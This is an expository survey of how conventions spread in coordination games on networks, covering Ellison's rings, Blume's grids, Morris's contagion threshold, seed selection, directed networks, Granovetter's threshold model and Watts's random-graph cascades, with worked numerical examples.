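A single mistake in the other direction does not spread. Suppose everyone is on action 1 and player 10 switches to 0. Player 9 still has player 8 on action 1, and player 11 still has player 12, so neither follows. Player 10 has two neighbours on action 1 and returns to it at the next revision. Even a long run of players on action 0 shrinks, because the player at each end has a neighbour on action 1 just outside it. Action 0 can take over only if no two adjacent players remain on action 1, which requires mistakes by at least half the players. On a ring of 100 players, a switch to action 0 therefore takes at least 50 mistakes, compared with one for a switch to action 1.

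When players have more neighbours, it takes more mistakes to start the move to action 1. If each player has k neighbours on each side, k adjacent players on action 1 make up half the neighbours of the next player along, who then wants to switch to it. Once k + 1 adjacent players use action 1, each has at least k neighbours on it and none will switch back. Weidenholzer shows that the waiting time to reach all-1 is of order 1/εᵏ, while leaving all-1 takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes on a ring of N players. With four neighbours on each side and 1,000 players, four mistakes can start the move to all-1, and the move back takes at least 200. The exponent k depends on the number of neighbours, so it stays the same as the population grows.

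In Ellison's original model all players revise simultaneously, which changes how action 1 begins to spread. If a single player on the two-neighbour ring switches to action 1 by mistake, both neighbours switch to action 1 while that player switches back, producing a widening pattern of alternating actions. Two adjacent mistakes avoid this because each player keeps the other on action 1, and the block grows by one player at each end every period.

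Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, explain why the original proof gives a time that doesn't depend on the size of the ring. The proof begins with a small stretch of players and assumes the worst case, in which nobody outside the stretch ever uses action 1. Even then, all the players in the stretch are very likely to be playing action 1 after some fixed time T. The full ring consists of many such stretches, and in a coordination game the links between them can only speed up the spread of action 1, so the same T works for a ring of any length.

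For players who revise one at a time, Ellison and colleagues also bounded the expected time until action 1 is a best response for at least a share 1 − 4ε of the players. From any starting state on a two-neighbour ring, this time is at most 2/ε². With one mistake in ten (ε = 0.1), the expected time to reach 60 per cent of the players is at most 200 revisions per player, whatever the ring's size. The proof tracks a weighted sum of two quantities: the share of players for whom action 1 is a best response, and 3ε times the share who use it. Neither share is enough on its own. If the two actions alternate around the ring, for example, the expected share using action 1 stays the same at the next revision. The weighted sum rises on average by at least ε² per unit of time until the target is reached, and its total rise is less than 2, which gives the bound.

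The bound is loose when mistakes are rare. At ε = 0.01 it allows 20,000 revisions per player, but a rough calculation gives about a dozen. The edge of a spreading block advances by about one player per unit of time, so a spread that begins s players away takes about s units to arrive. Over T units, a spread could have reached a given player from about T² combinations of starting place and time. A spread starts at each with probability 2ε/3, so at ε = 0.01 the expected number of arrivals reaches one when T is about 12.

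### Rectangles on a grid

The ring is unusually favourable to action 1 because a block has only two ends, and the player just outside either end has half their neighbours in the block. On a square grid, each player has four neighbours (above, below, left and right). If q is below 1/4, one neighbour on action 1 is still enough to make a player choose it, so action 1 spreads as it does on the ring. Blume proved that action 1 is certain to spread to everyone else from two adjacent players, and that it does so from a single player with probability 4/5, the chance that one of the four neighbours revises before that player does.

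With q between 1/4 and 1/2, a player needs two neighbours on action 1. If an L-shaped block of players, with arms two players wide, is on action 1 and everyone else is on action 0, the player in the inner corner of the L touches both arms and switches. That gives the players next to the corner a second neighbour on action 1, and the L fills in until it is a rectangle. The spread then stops, because a player outside a straight side touches only one member of the block. The members stay on action 1, since even those at the corners have two neighbours inside. Blume showed that best responses always lead to such a pattern, with separate rectangles of action 1 far enough apart that no player between them touches two. Smaller or thinner groups can disappear.

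A single mistake can restart the growth. Suppose a player beside one side of the rectangle switches to action 1 by mistake. The next player along that side now has two neighbours on action 1, one in the rectangle and one in the new row, and wants to switch too. Action 1 then spreads to both ends of the row. The row behaves like part of the two-neighbour ring because each player in it already has one neighbour on action 1 and needs only one more.

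Mistakes can also shrink the block. If one member of a two-by-two square switches to 0, the two members next to it are each left with one neighbour on action 1, and the whole square can disappear. Larger blocks are harder to remove, because eliminating a side of ten players takes at least five mistakes, for instance by every second player, before the players who made them revise again. Adding a row takes only one mistake, and a longer side has more places where it can happen. A large enough block therefore tends to grow. Montanari and Saberi point out that physicists had long studied the same process as nucleation, and that the size a block needs in order to grow does not depend on the size of the grid.

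In 2000 Ellison analysed a grid whose opposite edges are joined, so that every player has four neighbours, and Weidenholzer sets out the argument. Starting from all-0, if two diagonal neighbours switch to action 1 by mistake, the other two corners of their square switch as well, because each now has two neighbours playing 1. Further single mistakes can then enlarge the square. The wait for two mistakes close together is of order 1/ε², and the wait for each later one is only of order 1/ε, so the whole move takes time of order 1/ε² as mistakes become rare. Once everyone plays action 1, it recovers from mistakes as long as one complete row and one complete column still use it. Leaving no such row and column takes at least as many mistakes as there are players along the shorter side of the grid. The risk-dominant convention therefore prevails, and the order of the waiting time does not depend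 on the population size, even though no small group could spread action 1 by best responses alone.

### Wider neighbourhoods without mistakes

In Blume's 1995 article on best-response revision, players revise one at a time, at random moments, and always choose a best response. Because they never make mistakes, the starting state has to play the role that mistakes played in Ellison's models.

Blocks stop growing on the four-neighbour grid because a player just outside a straight side has only one of four neighbours in the block. Wider neighbourhoods bring that share closer to one half. If neighbours are all the players within a distance of 5, each player has 80. For a player just outside a long straight edge, 10 of the 80 are in the same row, outside the block, and half of the other 70 are inside it. The share is 35/80, or about 44 per cent. The edge of a disk curves away from the player,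 which lowers the share slightly, though less for larger disks. Blume calculated that with this neighbourhood an initial disk of radius 14, some 600 players, will take over a population of any size if q is below 0.42.

More generally, he proved that for any q below 1/2, action 1 spreads from some finite group once the neighbourhoods are wide enough, though the group may have to be large. If the neighbourhoods widen but the initial group stays the same, the spread eventually stops, because the adopters become a smaller share of each player's neighbours. In Blume's simulations on a grid of 41 by 41 players, the disk of initial adopters needed to convert the population grew with both q and the width of the neighbourhoods. Even with wide neighbourhoods, the disk contained a much smaller share of the population than q, the share needed in a mixed population.

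Blume also let players respond to a weighted average of their neighbourhood and the whole population. Near a large disk, almost half the neighbourhood uses action 1, while the population as a whole may use hardly any. With weight α on the population, the average is close to (1 − α)/2, so action 1 can still spread when α is below 1 − 2q. For q = 0.4, this limit is one fifth. At the same q, if a tenth of the players start on action 1 and the population has a weight above two thirds, everyone ends on action 0, because the average is below 0.4 even for a player whose neighbours all use action 1.

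Ellison and colleagues studied a ring where a player who revises looks at both immediate neighbours and two people drawn at random from the population, and chooses action 1 if at least two of the four are playing it. While action 1 is rare, a player at the edge of a block of action 1 usually sees only one person playing it, the neighbour inside the block, so without mistakes blocks shrink. Frequent mistakes change this by scattering action 1 through the population, so that it turns up in the random draws. They proved that if the share of choices that are mistakes, ε, is above 6.5 per cent, the share of players on action 1 rises above 1 − 1.5ε in a time that does not grow with the population. If one choice in ten is a mistake, more than 85 per cent of players end up on action 1.

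Local interaction does not speed up best responses themselves. If more than a share q of a mixed population starts on action 1, each player chooses it at their first revision and never changes again, so the time to full coordination grows only with the logarithm of the population. With local interaction, the boundary between the two actions has to move across the grid, and Blume showed that the time grows with the length of the side. Ellison's rings are faster because they need fewer simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are rare, a mixed population spends almost all of the time waiting for enough of them to coincide.

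### Random starts

Blume's growth result needs wide neighbourhoods if q is between 1/4 and 1/2. In *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation*, Lee and Valentinyi (2000) returned to the grid with four neighbours, where every finite group stops growing once it forms a rectangle. In their model, each player starts on action 1 with positive probability, and nobody makes mistakes afterwards. They proved that a sufficiently large population almost surely ends with everyone on action 1. Their earlier paper, *Interactive contagion* (1997), contrasts this interactive mechanism with the "autonomous" spread from a single group that other game theorists had studied.

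Two-by-two squares of players on action 1 can convert a population together, even though each square would stop growing on its own. All four players in such a square keep playing action 1, because each has two neighbours inside it. A random start scatters these squares over the grid. When a rectangle of players on action 1 reaches one of these squares, the player next to both switches, and a new row fills in just as it does after a mistake. The order in which players revise doesn't matter, because the squares are permanent and each switch to action 1 only strengthens other players' incentive to choose it.

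A longer side is more likely to meet a square. Suppose half the players start on action 1, so each square is complete with probability 1/16. A side of 100 players has room for 50 separate squares along it, and the probability that none is complete is (15/16)⁵⁰, about 4 per cent. For a side of 200, it is below 0.2 per cent. The chance of stopping falls so quickly with length that a rectangle has a positive probability of never stopping, and in a large enough grid at least one almost certainly never stops.

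The required size can be enormous. If one player in ten starts on action 1, a given square is complete with probability 1/10,000, and a side would need about 65,000 players to have the same 4 per cent chance of meeting no complete square. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because adopters outside complete squares can also help a row to fill before they switch back. The result still depends on adopters being scattered everywhere from the start. If an innovation starts with one small group and everyone else is on action 0, the group's rectangle has no adopters beyond its edge to join up with.

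## Spread from a small group on any network (from 2000)

On the ring, two adjacent players can bring everyone over to action 1 at any q below 1/2, but on the four-neighbour grid no finite group can do this by best responses alone once q exceeds 1/4. Rings and grids are too special to show which features of a network's shape cause this difference. Morris identified the features that matter on any network.

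Morris considers an infinite network in which a path connects any two players and nobody has more than M neighbours. Players make no mistakes. The contagion threshold of the network is the largest q at which best responses spread action 1 from some finite group to everyone. The infinite population is a convenience that makes any finite starting group a negligible share of the whole, and Morris expects similar results for large finite populations.

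### What blocks the spread and what carries it

Morris showed that the threshold is the same whether or not adopters can switch back. Suppose action 1 spreads from a small group when adoption is permanent. Once all the group's neighbours have adopted, everyone then on action 1 can serve as a new starting group, which is still finite. The original members now have all their neighbours on action 1, and each of the others had at least a share q of their neighbours on it when they joined, so nobody in the new group wants to go back. Below the threshold, some finite group converts everyone regardless of the order in which players revise, as long as they keep getting chances to do so.

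One description of the threshold uses the groups that resist action 1, and the other uses the order in which players adopt it.

A group that starts on action 0 resists if each member has more than a share 1 − q of their neighbours inside it, because the share outside is then too small to make any member switch. If action 1 stops spreading, the players who never adopt it form such a group, since each has less than a share q of their neighbours among the adopters. If the spread fails from every finite group, the resisting group must always be infinite, because adding a finite number of holdouts to the starting group would let action 1 reach everyone. The contagion threshold is therefore the smallest p such that, whichever finite group we remove, the remaining players include an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group.

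The other description uses a list of the players in which, from some point onwards, at least a share p of each player's neighbours appear earlier. If everyone before that point starts on action 1 and q is at most p, the remaining players switch one after another in list order. Conversely, if action 1 spreads to everyone, listing the players in the order they adopt it gives such a list with p = q. The contagion threshold is the largest p for which such a list exists.

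The two descriptions make thresholds easy to calculate. Any resisting group that no finite starting group can reach gives an upper bound on the threshold, and any list gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, that value is the threshold.

| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 |
| Grid in m dimensions | 2m | 1/(2m) |
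| Square grid with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/8 |
| Square grid, neighbours up to two steps away in each direction | 24 | 5/12 |
| Regions of m players along a line | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy, m subordinates each | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) |

On the grid in m dimensions, the players on one side of a flat boundary form a (2m − 1)/(2m)-cohesive group, because each player at the boundary has one neighbour across it and 2m − 1 on their own side. For any finite set of initial adopters, there is a group of this kind that contains none of them, so the threshold is at most 1/(2m). It can't be lower, because at q = 1/(2m) one adopting neighbour is enough for any player to adopt.

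When diagonal neighbours count, a player at a straight boundary has three neighbours across it and five on their own side, two along the boundary and three behind. The threshold is therefore at most 3/8. Listing the players by their distance from a central point shows that it is also at least 3/8. A line through a distant player, at right angles to the direction of the centre, contains at most two of that player's neighbours. The rest divide equally between its two sides, so at least three are on the central side. If the player is far enough out, those three are nearer to the centre and come earlier in the list.

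On the plain grid, the threshold falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but when diagonal neighbours are included it never falls below 1/3. Morris used this comparison to warn against concluding from the plain grid that richer interaction prevents spread.

In the hierarchy, each player except the one at the top has one superior and m subordinates. A player and everyone below them form a branch, which is m/(m + 1)-cohesive because only the player at its head has a neighbour outside it. Infinitely many branches contain no one from a finite starting group. The regions are like villages along a road, where everyone knows everyone in their own village and one person in each of the two adjacent villages. Two neighbouring villages together are therefore m/(m + 1)-cohesive, and so is everything beyond a given village.

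Even when q is below the contagion threshold, some small groups fail to spread their action. On the grid with diagonals at q = 0.3, a player needs three of eight neighbours on action 1. A two-by-two square keeps playing action 1 because each member has three neighbours inside it, but it doesn't spread because anyone outside touches at most two members. From a three-by-three square, action 1 spreads to the whole grid. The player outside the middle of each side touches three members and switches. The players next to them along each side then have three neighbours on action 1 and switch too, followed by the corners. This completes a five-by-five square, which grows in the same way.

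### Why no threshold exceeds one half

No threshold in the table is above 1/2, and Morris proved that this is true of every network by counting the links between players who have adopted and players who have not.

Suppose a network had a threshold above 1/2. Its players could then be listed so that everyone after the first K players has more than half of their neighbours earlier in the list. The first K players start on action 1, and the rest adopt it in order. When a player with f earlier neighbours and g later ones adopts it, f links stop connecting adopters to non-adopters, and g links begin to. Because f is greater than g, the number of links between adopters and non-adopters falls by at least one each time. That number is at most KM at the start, so it would eventually become negative. This is impossible, so no network can have a threshold above 1/2.

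Action 1 is risk-dominated when q is above 1/2, so a risk-dominated action can never spread by best responses from a finite group to an infinite network. In this case each new adopter reduces the number of crossing links by at least one, so K starters can convert at most KM others. On the grid with diagonals, ten starters can convert at most 80 players. When q is below 1/2, the number of crossing links can rise as players adopt, and whether it rises in a way that sustains the spread depends on the network.

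### Slow growth and uniformity

Morris identified two properties that together keep the threshold near 1/2. The first is slow neighbourhood growth, which means that the number of players within n steps of any starting group grows more slowly than every exponential function of n. This tends to happen when people's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, because each extra step then reaches few new people.

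The second property is uniformity. It requires that, when players are listed by their number of steps from some finite group, the share of a player's neighbours who come earlier in the list is about the same for all players far from the group. If these shares differ by at most δ and growth is slow, the contagion threshold is at least 1/2 − δ.

To see why, suppose that no distant player had more than a third of their neighbours earlier in the list. Each would then have at least twice as many later neighbours as earlier ones. Summed over all the players n steps away, this means there would be at least twice as many links outwards to the next layer as back to the previous one. Links within a layer count as earlier for one player and later for the other, which only strengthens the inequality. The number of links between layers would therefore at least double at every step, and because nobody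 has more than M links, the number of players would also grow exponentially. The same contradiction arises for any largest share below one half. The largest share must therefore be at least 1/2, everyone else's is at least 1/2 − δ, and action 1 spreads outwards along the list at any q up to that level.

Both properties are needed. The hierarchy is uniform, because every player below the top has exactly one of its m + 1 neighbours in an earlier layer. But its layers grow by a factor of m at each step, and its threshold is only 1/(m + 1). The plain grid grows slowly, but its layers around a single starting player are not uniform. They are diamond-shaped, and most players in a layer have two of their four neighbours in the previous layer, while those at the corners have one. These shares differ by 1/4, and the threshold is exactly 1/2 − 1/4.

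Morris explains that an action must spread slowly at first to keep spreading. If it spreads fast early on, it reaches people who have little contact with one another, so the next person has too few neighbours who have adopted it.

In real acquaintance networks, the number of people reached appears to grow quickly with each step. Stanley Milgram reported in 1967 that two randomly chosen Americans were typically five steps apart, and estimated that each person had about 500 acquaintances. Morris compared this distance with two extremes for a population of 200 million. If acquaintances' circles never overlapped, three steps would reach 125 million people. If everyone stood in a circle and knew the 250 people on each side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps. Five steps is much closer to the first extreme. However, in a 1961 study of junior high school students, Anatol Rapoport and William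 Horvath found that the number of people reached grew quickly through seventh- and eighth-best friends but much more slowly through best and second-best friends.

Fast growth need not prevent spread, though. Morris constructed a network in which everyone has r neighbours on each side along a line and also belongs to a hierarchy with m subordinates. If the players are listed outwards from the middle of the line, each has at least r of their 2r + m + 1 neighbours earlier in the list. With r = 100 and m = 10, the number of people within reach grows about tenfold or more with every step, yet the threshold is at least 100/211, or 0.47. Most of each player's ties are local, and the action spreads through these, while a few long ties produce the fast growth. Such a network is at least compatible with Milgram's finding of short distances between strangers, so that finding is not good evidence that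 conventions can't spread.

### Lasting divisions and communities

A network on which action 1 does not spread easily from small groups also tends to have split equilibria, in which both actions persist. Morris proved that if neighbourhoods grow slowly and the contagion threshold is ξ, a split equilibrium exists for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ. On the square grid, this range is 1/4 to 3/4.

The proof needs two separate groups, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. When q is between ξ and 1/2, slow growth provides the first group. In a large enough ball of players, the outermost layer is a tiny fraction of the total. The proof removes this layer, then keeps removing anyone who has more than half their neighbours among those already removed. By the link count, the players removed this way number at most M times those in the outermost layer, so some players remain if the layer is small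 enough. Each of them has at least half their neighbours in the remaining group, so the group is 1/2-cohesive and therefore q-cohesive. The second group comes from the definition of the threshold in terms of resistance, which implies that outside any finite group there is an infinite (1 − ξ)-cohesive one. This group is also (1 − q)-cohesive because q is at least ξ. For q above 1/2, the same argument works with the actions swapped.

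Since ξ is never above 1/2, slow growth guarantees a split equilibrium whenever the two actions are equally attractive. A split can also exist without slow growth. In a hierarchy where each person has two subordinates, a branch well below the top can keep one action while everyone else keeps the other, for any q from 1/3 to 2/3. A split is also possible when q is below ξ, as the stalled two-by-two square on the diagonal grid shows.

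In *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, Jackson and Storms (2017) studied how a society can divide by looking at all its equilibria together, rather than at a single split equilibrium. They define an atom as a group of people who adopt the same behaviour as each other in every equilibrium, and use the atoms to define a society's behavioural communities. In the eight-player network of two groups of four joined by a bridge, each group is an atom at q = 0.4, because its members always adopt the same behaviour but the two groups may differ. At q = 0.2 the only equilibria are the two conventions, so all eight players form a single atom.

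Standard community detection uses only the links, so it would find the same two groups at either value of q. But the best choice of initial adopters for spreading a new behaviour depends on q. At q = 0.2, a single initial adopter is enough to convert all eight players, so a second one in the other group adds nothing. At q = 0.4, one adopter in each group may convert no one else, while two in the same group convert that group. Jackson and Storms found that choosing initial adopters by atoms produced significantly more diffusion than choosing them by standard community detection.

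They also use observed behaviour to estimate how strongly people respond to their friends. For example, if the eight players all have the same threshold q and are playing best responses, an observer who sees a lasting division between the two groups can infer that q lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

When both actions have the same payoff, equilibria are also closely related to minimum cuts, which divide a graph in two by separating as few edges as possible. With q = 1/2, the potential is half the number of matched edges, so a player who gains by switching always reduces the number of edges between the two camps. In an equilibrium, no single player can reduce that number by switching. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* therefore describes equilibria as local versions of the minimum cut. The minimum cut itself is always an equilibrium, unless one camp has only a single player.

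If the graph can be drawn without crossing edges, the boundary between the camps forms a set of closed loops in the dual graph. The dual graph has a point in every region of the drawing, including the outside, and joins two points across each edge that separates their regions. A ring of dual edges surrounds each player, one for each neighbour, and the boundary consists of the dual edges that separate players on different actions. If more than half of a player's ring is on the boundary, most of the player's neighbours are in the other camp, so the player's best response is to switch. The boundary then follows the rest of the ring, which is shorter. Best responses by one player at a time therefore keep shortening the boundary, and a split is an equilibrium when no such move can shorten its boundary.

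The paper compares this to stretching a rubber band around a polyhedron. If the band slides off wherever it starts, only the two conventions can last. If the polyhedron has a waist, the band can catch there. The comparison is exact only in the limit of very fine networks, and it doesn't make equilibria easier to compute.

Away from equal payoffs, the boundary is under pressure as well as tension. Let D be the total number of neighbours of the players on action 1, counting each player's neighbours separately, and let C be the number of edges between the camps. With E edges in all, the potential can be rewritten as

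Φ = qE + ½[(1 − 2q)D − C].

When q is below 1/2, each player who switches to action 1 raises the first term in the brackets, which can offset a somewhat longer boundary. In the network of eight players, action 1 therefore crosses the bridge at q = 0.2 but not at q = 0.4. When the second group's bridge player switches, the boundary grows by two edges and the first term rises by 4(1 − 2q), which is 2.4 at q = 0.2 but only 0.8 at q = 0.4.

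### Choosing seeds in a finite network

In a finite network, the practical question is who will follow if particular players adopt action 1 and stay with it. Matthew Jackson adapted Morris's resistance condition to this case in 2008. The initial adopters, or seeds, convert everyone exactly when no group among the remaining players is more than (1 − q)-cohesive. Applying the condition directly requires checking every subset of the remaining players, and thirty players have more than a billion subsets.

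*Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects* (Higgins and Sabarwal, 2023) avoids checking every group that might resist by using the same upward search that finds the lowest equilibrium. The seeds stay on action 1 and everyone else starts on action 0. In each round, every player with at least a share q of neighbours on action 1 switches to it. If some players are still on action 0 when the switching stops, they form a group that resists. Otherwise, the seeds have converted the network. With thirty players besides the seeds, the search takes at most thirty rounds.

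Higgins and Sabarwal extend the method to find the largest q at which a given set of seeds leads everyone to adopt. They start at q = 1 and run the procedure until it stops. They then lower q just enough for the remaining player with the largest share of adopting neighbours to adopt, and continue. They don't need to restart after lowering q, because anyone who adopted at a higher q would also adopt at a lower one.

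In the eight-player example, if two ordinary members of the first group are seeds, the group's third ordinary member has two of three neighbours on action 1 and joins when q falls to 2/3. The bridge player then has three of four and joins as well. The second group's bridge player has only one adopting neighbour in four, so q must fall to 1/4 before that player joins, and everyone else follows. If an ordinary member of the second group is also a seed, that bridge player has two adopting neighbours in four, and all eight adopt at any q up to 1/2. This doesn't contradict the bound on contagion thresholds, which applies to a finite group in an infinite population. In a finite network, a large enough set of seeds can convert everyone at any q.

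Higgins and Sabarwal ran their procedure on 1,000-player networks in which a few players have very many neighbours, with seeds chosen at random. Networks with more links per player were harder to convert, because the same seeds made up a smaller share of each player's neighbourhood. They also let players respond to how common action 1 was among players they weren't linked to. When this effect was at full strength and the network had a low or moderate number of links, seeding 40 per cent of the players was enough to convert the rest at any q.

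Checking whether a set of seeds converts everyone is easy, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every network would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems for which nobody knows one. One of these is the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest group of players that includes at least one end of every edge.

Adding players to the network turns the vertex cover problem into a seeding problem. Let q be 1/3, and give each player with d neighbours another 2d neighbours who have no other ties. The player now has 3d neighbours and needs d of them on action 1. Seeding an added neighbour never achieves more than seeding the player they are tied to, so only original players need to be seeded. The added neighbours then won't adopt before the player does, so the player has to wait for all d original neighbours. Two unseeded players who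 are neighbours in the original network would wait for each other forever. The seeds must therefore include at least one end of every original edge, and any set that does so is enough. This makes the smallest set of seeds the smallest vertex cover, so a fast way to find one would also find the other.

A common shortcut for problems of this kind is to add one seed at a time, always choosing the one that brings in the most new adopters. This is guaranteed to do well when each extra seed contributes less as the set grows, but in coordination an extra seed often contributes more. In the network of eight players at q = 0.4, seeding only the first group's bridge player or only an ordinary member of the second group wins nobody else, so testing seeds one at a time gives no reason to pick either. Seeding both gives the second group's bridge player two adopting neighbours out of four, and the whole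 second group follows.

In the same example, seeds may later be free to reconsider. The first group's bridge player then has only one neighbour in four on action 1 and goes back to action 0. The second group stays on action 1, because its members now support one another. A seed can therefore be needed to start a change without keeping action 1 in the resulting equilibrium. If the seeds convert everyone before they reconsider, none of them has a reason to go back.

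### One-way and unequal ties

Morris assumed that if one player cares what another does, the second cares equally what the first does. He called this assumption substantive, and the bound of 1/2 depends on it. Suppose instead that everyone in the hierarchy pays attention only to their superior, except the player at the top, who pays attention to one subordinate. If those two start on action 1, they keep each other there, and everyone below follows, layer by layer. This works at any q, so even a strongly risk-dominated action can spread from two people to an infinite population. The link-counting argument fails here because a superior can influence any number of subordinates without responding to them.

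Ties of different strengths cause less trouble if both ends give a tie the same weight. Morris noted that many of his results extend easily to this case. The proof of the bound then adds up the weights of the ties across the frontier, and it still works if every tie has at least some positive minimum weight. Without a minimum it can fail, because the total weight across the frontier can keep falling without ever reaching zero. One example is a line that starts at one player and continues forever, with each tie half as strong as the one before it. Everyone after the first player has two thirds of their total weight on the earlier neighbour, so action 1 spreads from the first two players at any q up to 2/3.

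One-way ties also remove the potential that made sequential best responses settle. Suppose player A watches only B, B watches only C, and C watches only A. Start with A on action 1 and the others on action 0. If the players revise in the order C, A, B, C, A, B, each switches at every turn because the player they watch is on the other action. After six switches all three are back on their starting actions, so no quantity can rise with every switch the way the potential does on a network of mutual ties.

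Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, showed that random timing restores convergence. Players still find an action more attractive when more of the people they watch use it, so from any state some sequence of improving switches leads to an equilibrium. If players revise one at a time at random moments, they will eventually follow such a sequence. The cycle among A, B and C continues only while they revise in a particular order. If A revises before C in the starting state, A switches to action 0 and all three agree.

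The condition for split equilibria also carries over to directed and weighted networks. With equal payoffs, a network has no split equilibrium exactly when every division into two groups leaves somebody with more weight on the other group than on their own. Arditti and colleagues call such a network indecomposable. One of their examples has seven players. Player 2 watches only player 1, and each later player watches three others, at least two of whom have lower numbers. If the players were divided, the lowest-numbered player who disagreed with player 1 would want to switch, because most of the people that player watches have lower numbers and therefore agree with player 1. The network can therefore settle only on a convention. Like Morris's account of contagion, the argument lists the players so that each has enough earlier neighbours, but here the list rules out a lasting division whichever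 action player 1 has chosen.

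## When people differ in their thresholds (1978–2025)

Most of the results so far assume that everyone has the same threshold. Both actions can then coexist in equilibrium only if the network largely separates the people who choose one from the people who choose the other. But close neighbours often make opposite choices because they want different things. A household that would buy a new device even if nobody else had it may live next door to one that would refuse it even if everybody else did. The question is whether such a population still has anything like a convention and, if it has several, which one prevails.

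### A crowd of a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

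If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among respectable citizens. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

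To find the outcome for any set of thresholds, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, with thresholds now measured as shares of the crowd. If a share r has joined by one period, the share in the next period is F(r). Participation stops changing when F(r) = r, which is where the curve of F meets the 45-degree line on a graph. If people can also leave, participation rises wherever the curve is above the line and falls wherever it is below. A crossing is therefore stable if the curve passes from above the line to below it, and unstable if it passes from below to above.

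In the first crowd, the number of people with a threshold of n or less is n + 1, so the curve stays one person above the line. Changing one threshold makes the curve meet the line at the bottom. In a large mixed population with a common threshold q, the curve is a single step from 0 to 1 at q. The stable crossings are the two conventions, and the jump at q separates the starting points that lead to each. Thomas Schelling built a similar model at about the same time. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts his finding that a smooth distribution of thresholds can also have several equilibria.

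The number of rioters can change suddenly even without a gap in the list of thresholds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 25. As the standard deviation increases towards 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, although the mean threshold is still 25. At that point the two lower crossings merge and disappear, leaving only the one near the top.

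Chance has a similar effect when crowds form at random. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people with each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and 100 of them gather. With probability 0.37, the crowd includes nobody with threshold 0, and nobody riots. With probability 0.14, it includes one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent, and that person riots alone. More than half of these crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city.

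*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) questioned the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In its model, the probability of taking part rises smoothly as participation approaches a person's threshold, much as in logit response, and people can drop out again. In one version, people departed from their thresholds in about 3 per cent of choices on average. Such small errors removed most of the unpredictability, because someone who joins by chance can fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds. They could also start a riot in a crowd with no natural instigator. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups.

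Granovetter took a first step towards networks by letting people give more weight to their friends. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and someone with a threshold of 50 per cent has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting. If each friend counts double, this person perceives 63 out of 120 people rioting, or 52.5 per cent, which is enough to join. In simulations with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually stopped the riot, and the most common outcome was a single rioter. When no one had a threshold of 1, friendships made little difference, and the number of rioters rarely exceeded ten.

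### Cascades on random graphs

In a sparse network, people respond to only a few others. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) connected players at random, with a share p_k of them having k neighbours and an average of z neighbours per player. Each player has their own threshold, and players who adopt action 1 never switch back. Everyone except one player starts on action 0. Watts calls a cascade global if it reaches some fixed share of the network, however large the network is.

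Short loops are rare in a large, sparse random graph, so at first nobody has more than one adopting neighbour. The cascade can then grow only through players whom a single neighbour can tip, whom Watts calls vulnerable. A player with k neighbours is vulnerable if their threshold is at most 1/k, which happens with probability F(1/k).

Whether the cascade keeps growing depends on how many new edges it reaches at each step. Follow one edge from an adopter to a neighbour. Players with many neighbours are at the end of many edges, so this neighbour has k neighbours with probability kp_k/z, not p_k. The neighbour adopts with probability F(1/k) and then exposes k − 1 further players. Each edge therefore leads on average to

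(1/z) × Σ p_k k(k − 1) F(1/k)

new edges, where the sum runs over all values of k. If this number is above 1, the cascade has a positive chance of growing without limit. If it is below 1, a cascade from a single player dies out.

This is also the condition for vulnerable players to percolate, which means that in an infinite network a connected cluster of them contains a positive share of all players. If one member of a vulnerable cluster adopts action 1, all the others follow, because each needs only one adopting neighbour. Watts derived the condition by calculating the average size of vulnerable clusters, which becomes infinite when the number above reaches 1. He conjectured that global cascades require a percolating vulnerable cluster, and his simulations agreed closely with the prediction.

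A simple check is a random graph in which everyone has K neighbours and the same threshold q. If q is at most 1/K, everyone is vulnerable and the number is K − 1, which is above 1 when K is at least 3. If q is above 1/K, nobody is vulnerable and the number is 0. The limit is 1/3 for three neighbours and 1/4 for four. This matches Morris's contagion threshold for a hierarchy with the same number of neighbours, because a random graph also branches like a tree around any given player.

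When the number of neighbours varies, adding links can first help a cascade and then prevent it. Suppose each pair of players is equally likely to be linked and everyone has a threshold of 0.18, so that players with up to five neighbours are vulnerable.

| Average number of neighbours | New edges per edge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

Global cascades are possible when the average number of neighbours is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network is split into small pieces, and above it most players have too many neighbours for any one of them to change a player's choice.

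Near the lower end of the range, cascades come in all sizes, with large ones progressively rarer. Near the upper end, almost all cascades stop immediately, but the rare exception spreads to nearly everyone. In one set of 1,000 trials close to the upper end, Watts saw a single global cascade, started by a shock no larger than the other 999. A cascade this large can spread far beyond the vulnerable players, because once they have adopted, others have several adopting neighbours.

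Differences in thresholds make cascades more likely, but differences in the number of neighbours make them less likely. A player with a low threshold can be vulnerable and still have many neighbours to influence, whereas a player who is vulnerable only because of having few neighbours can influence only those few.

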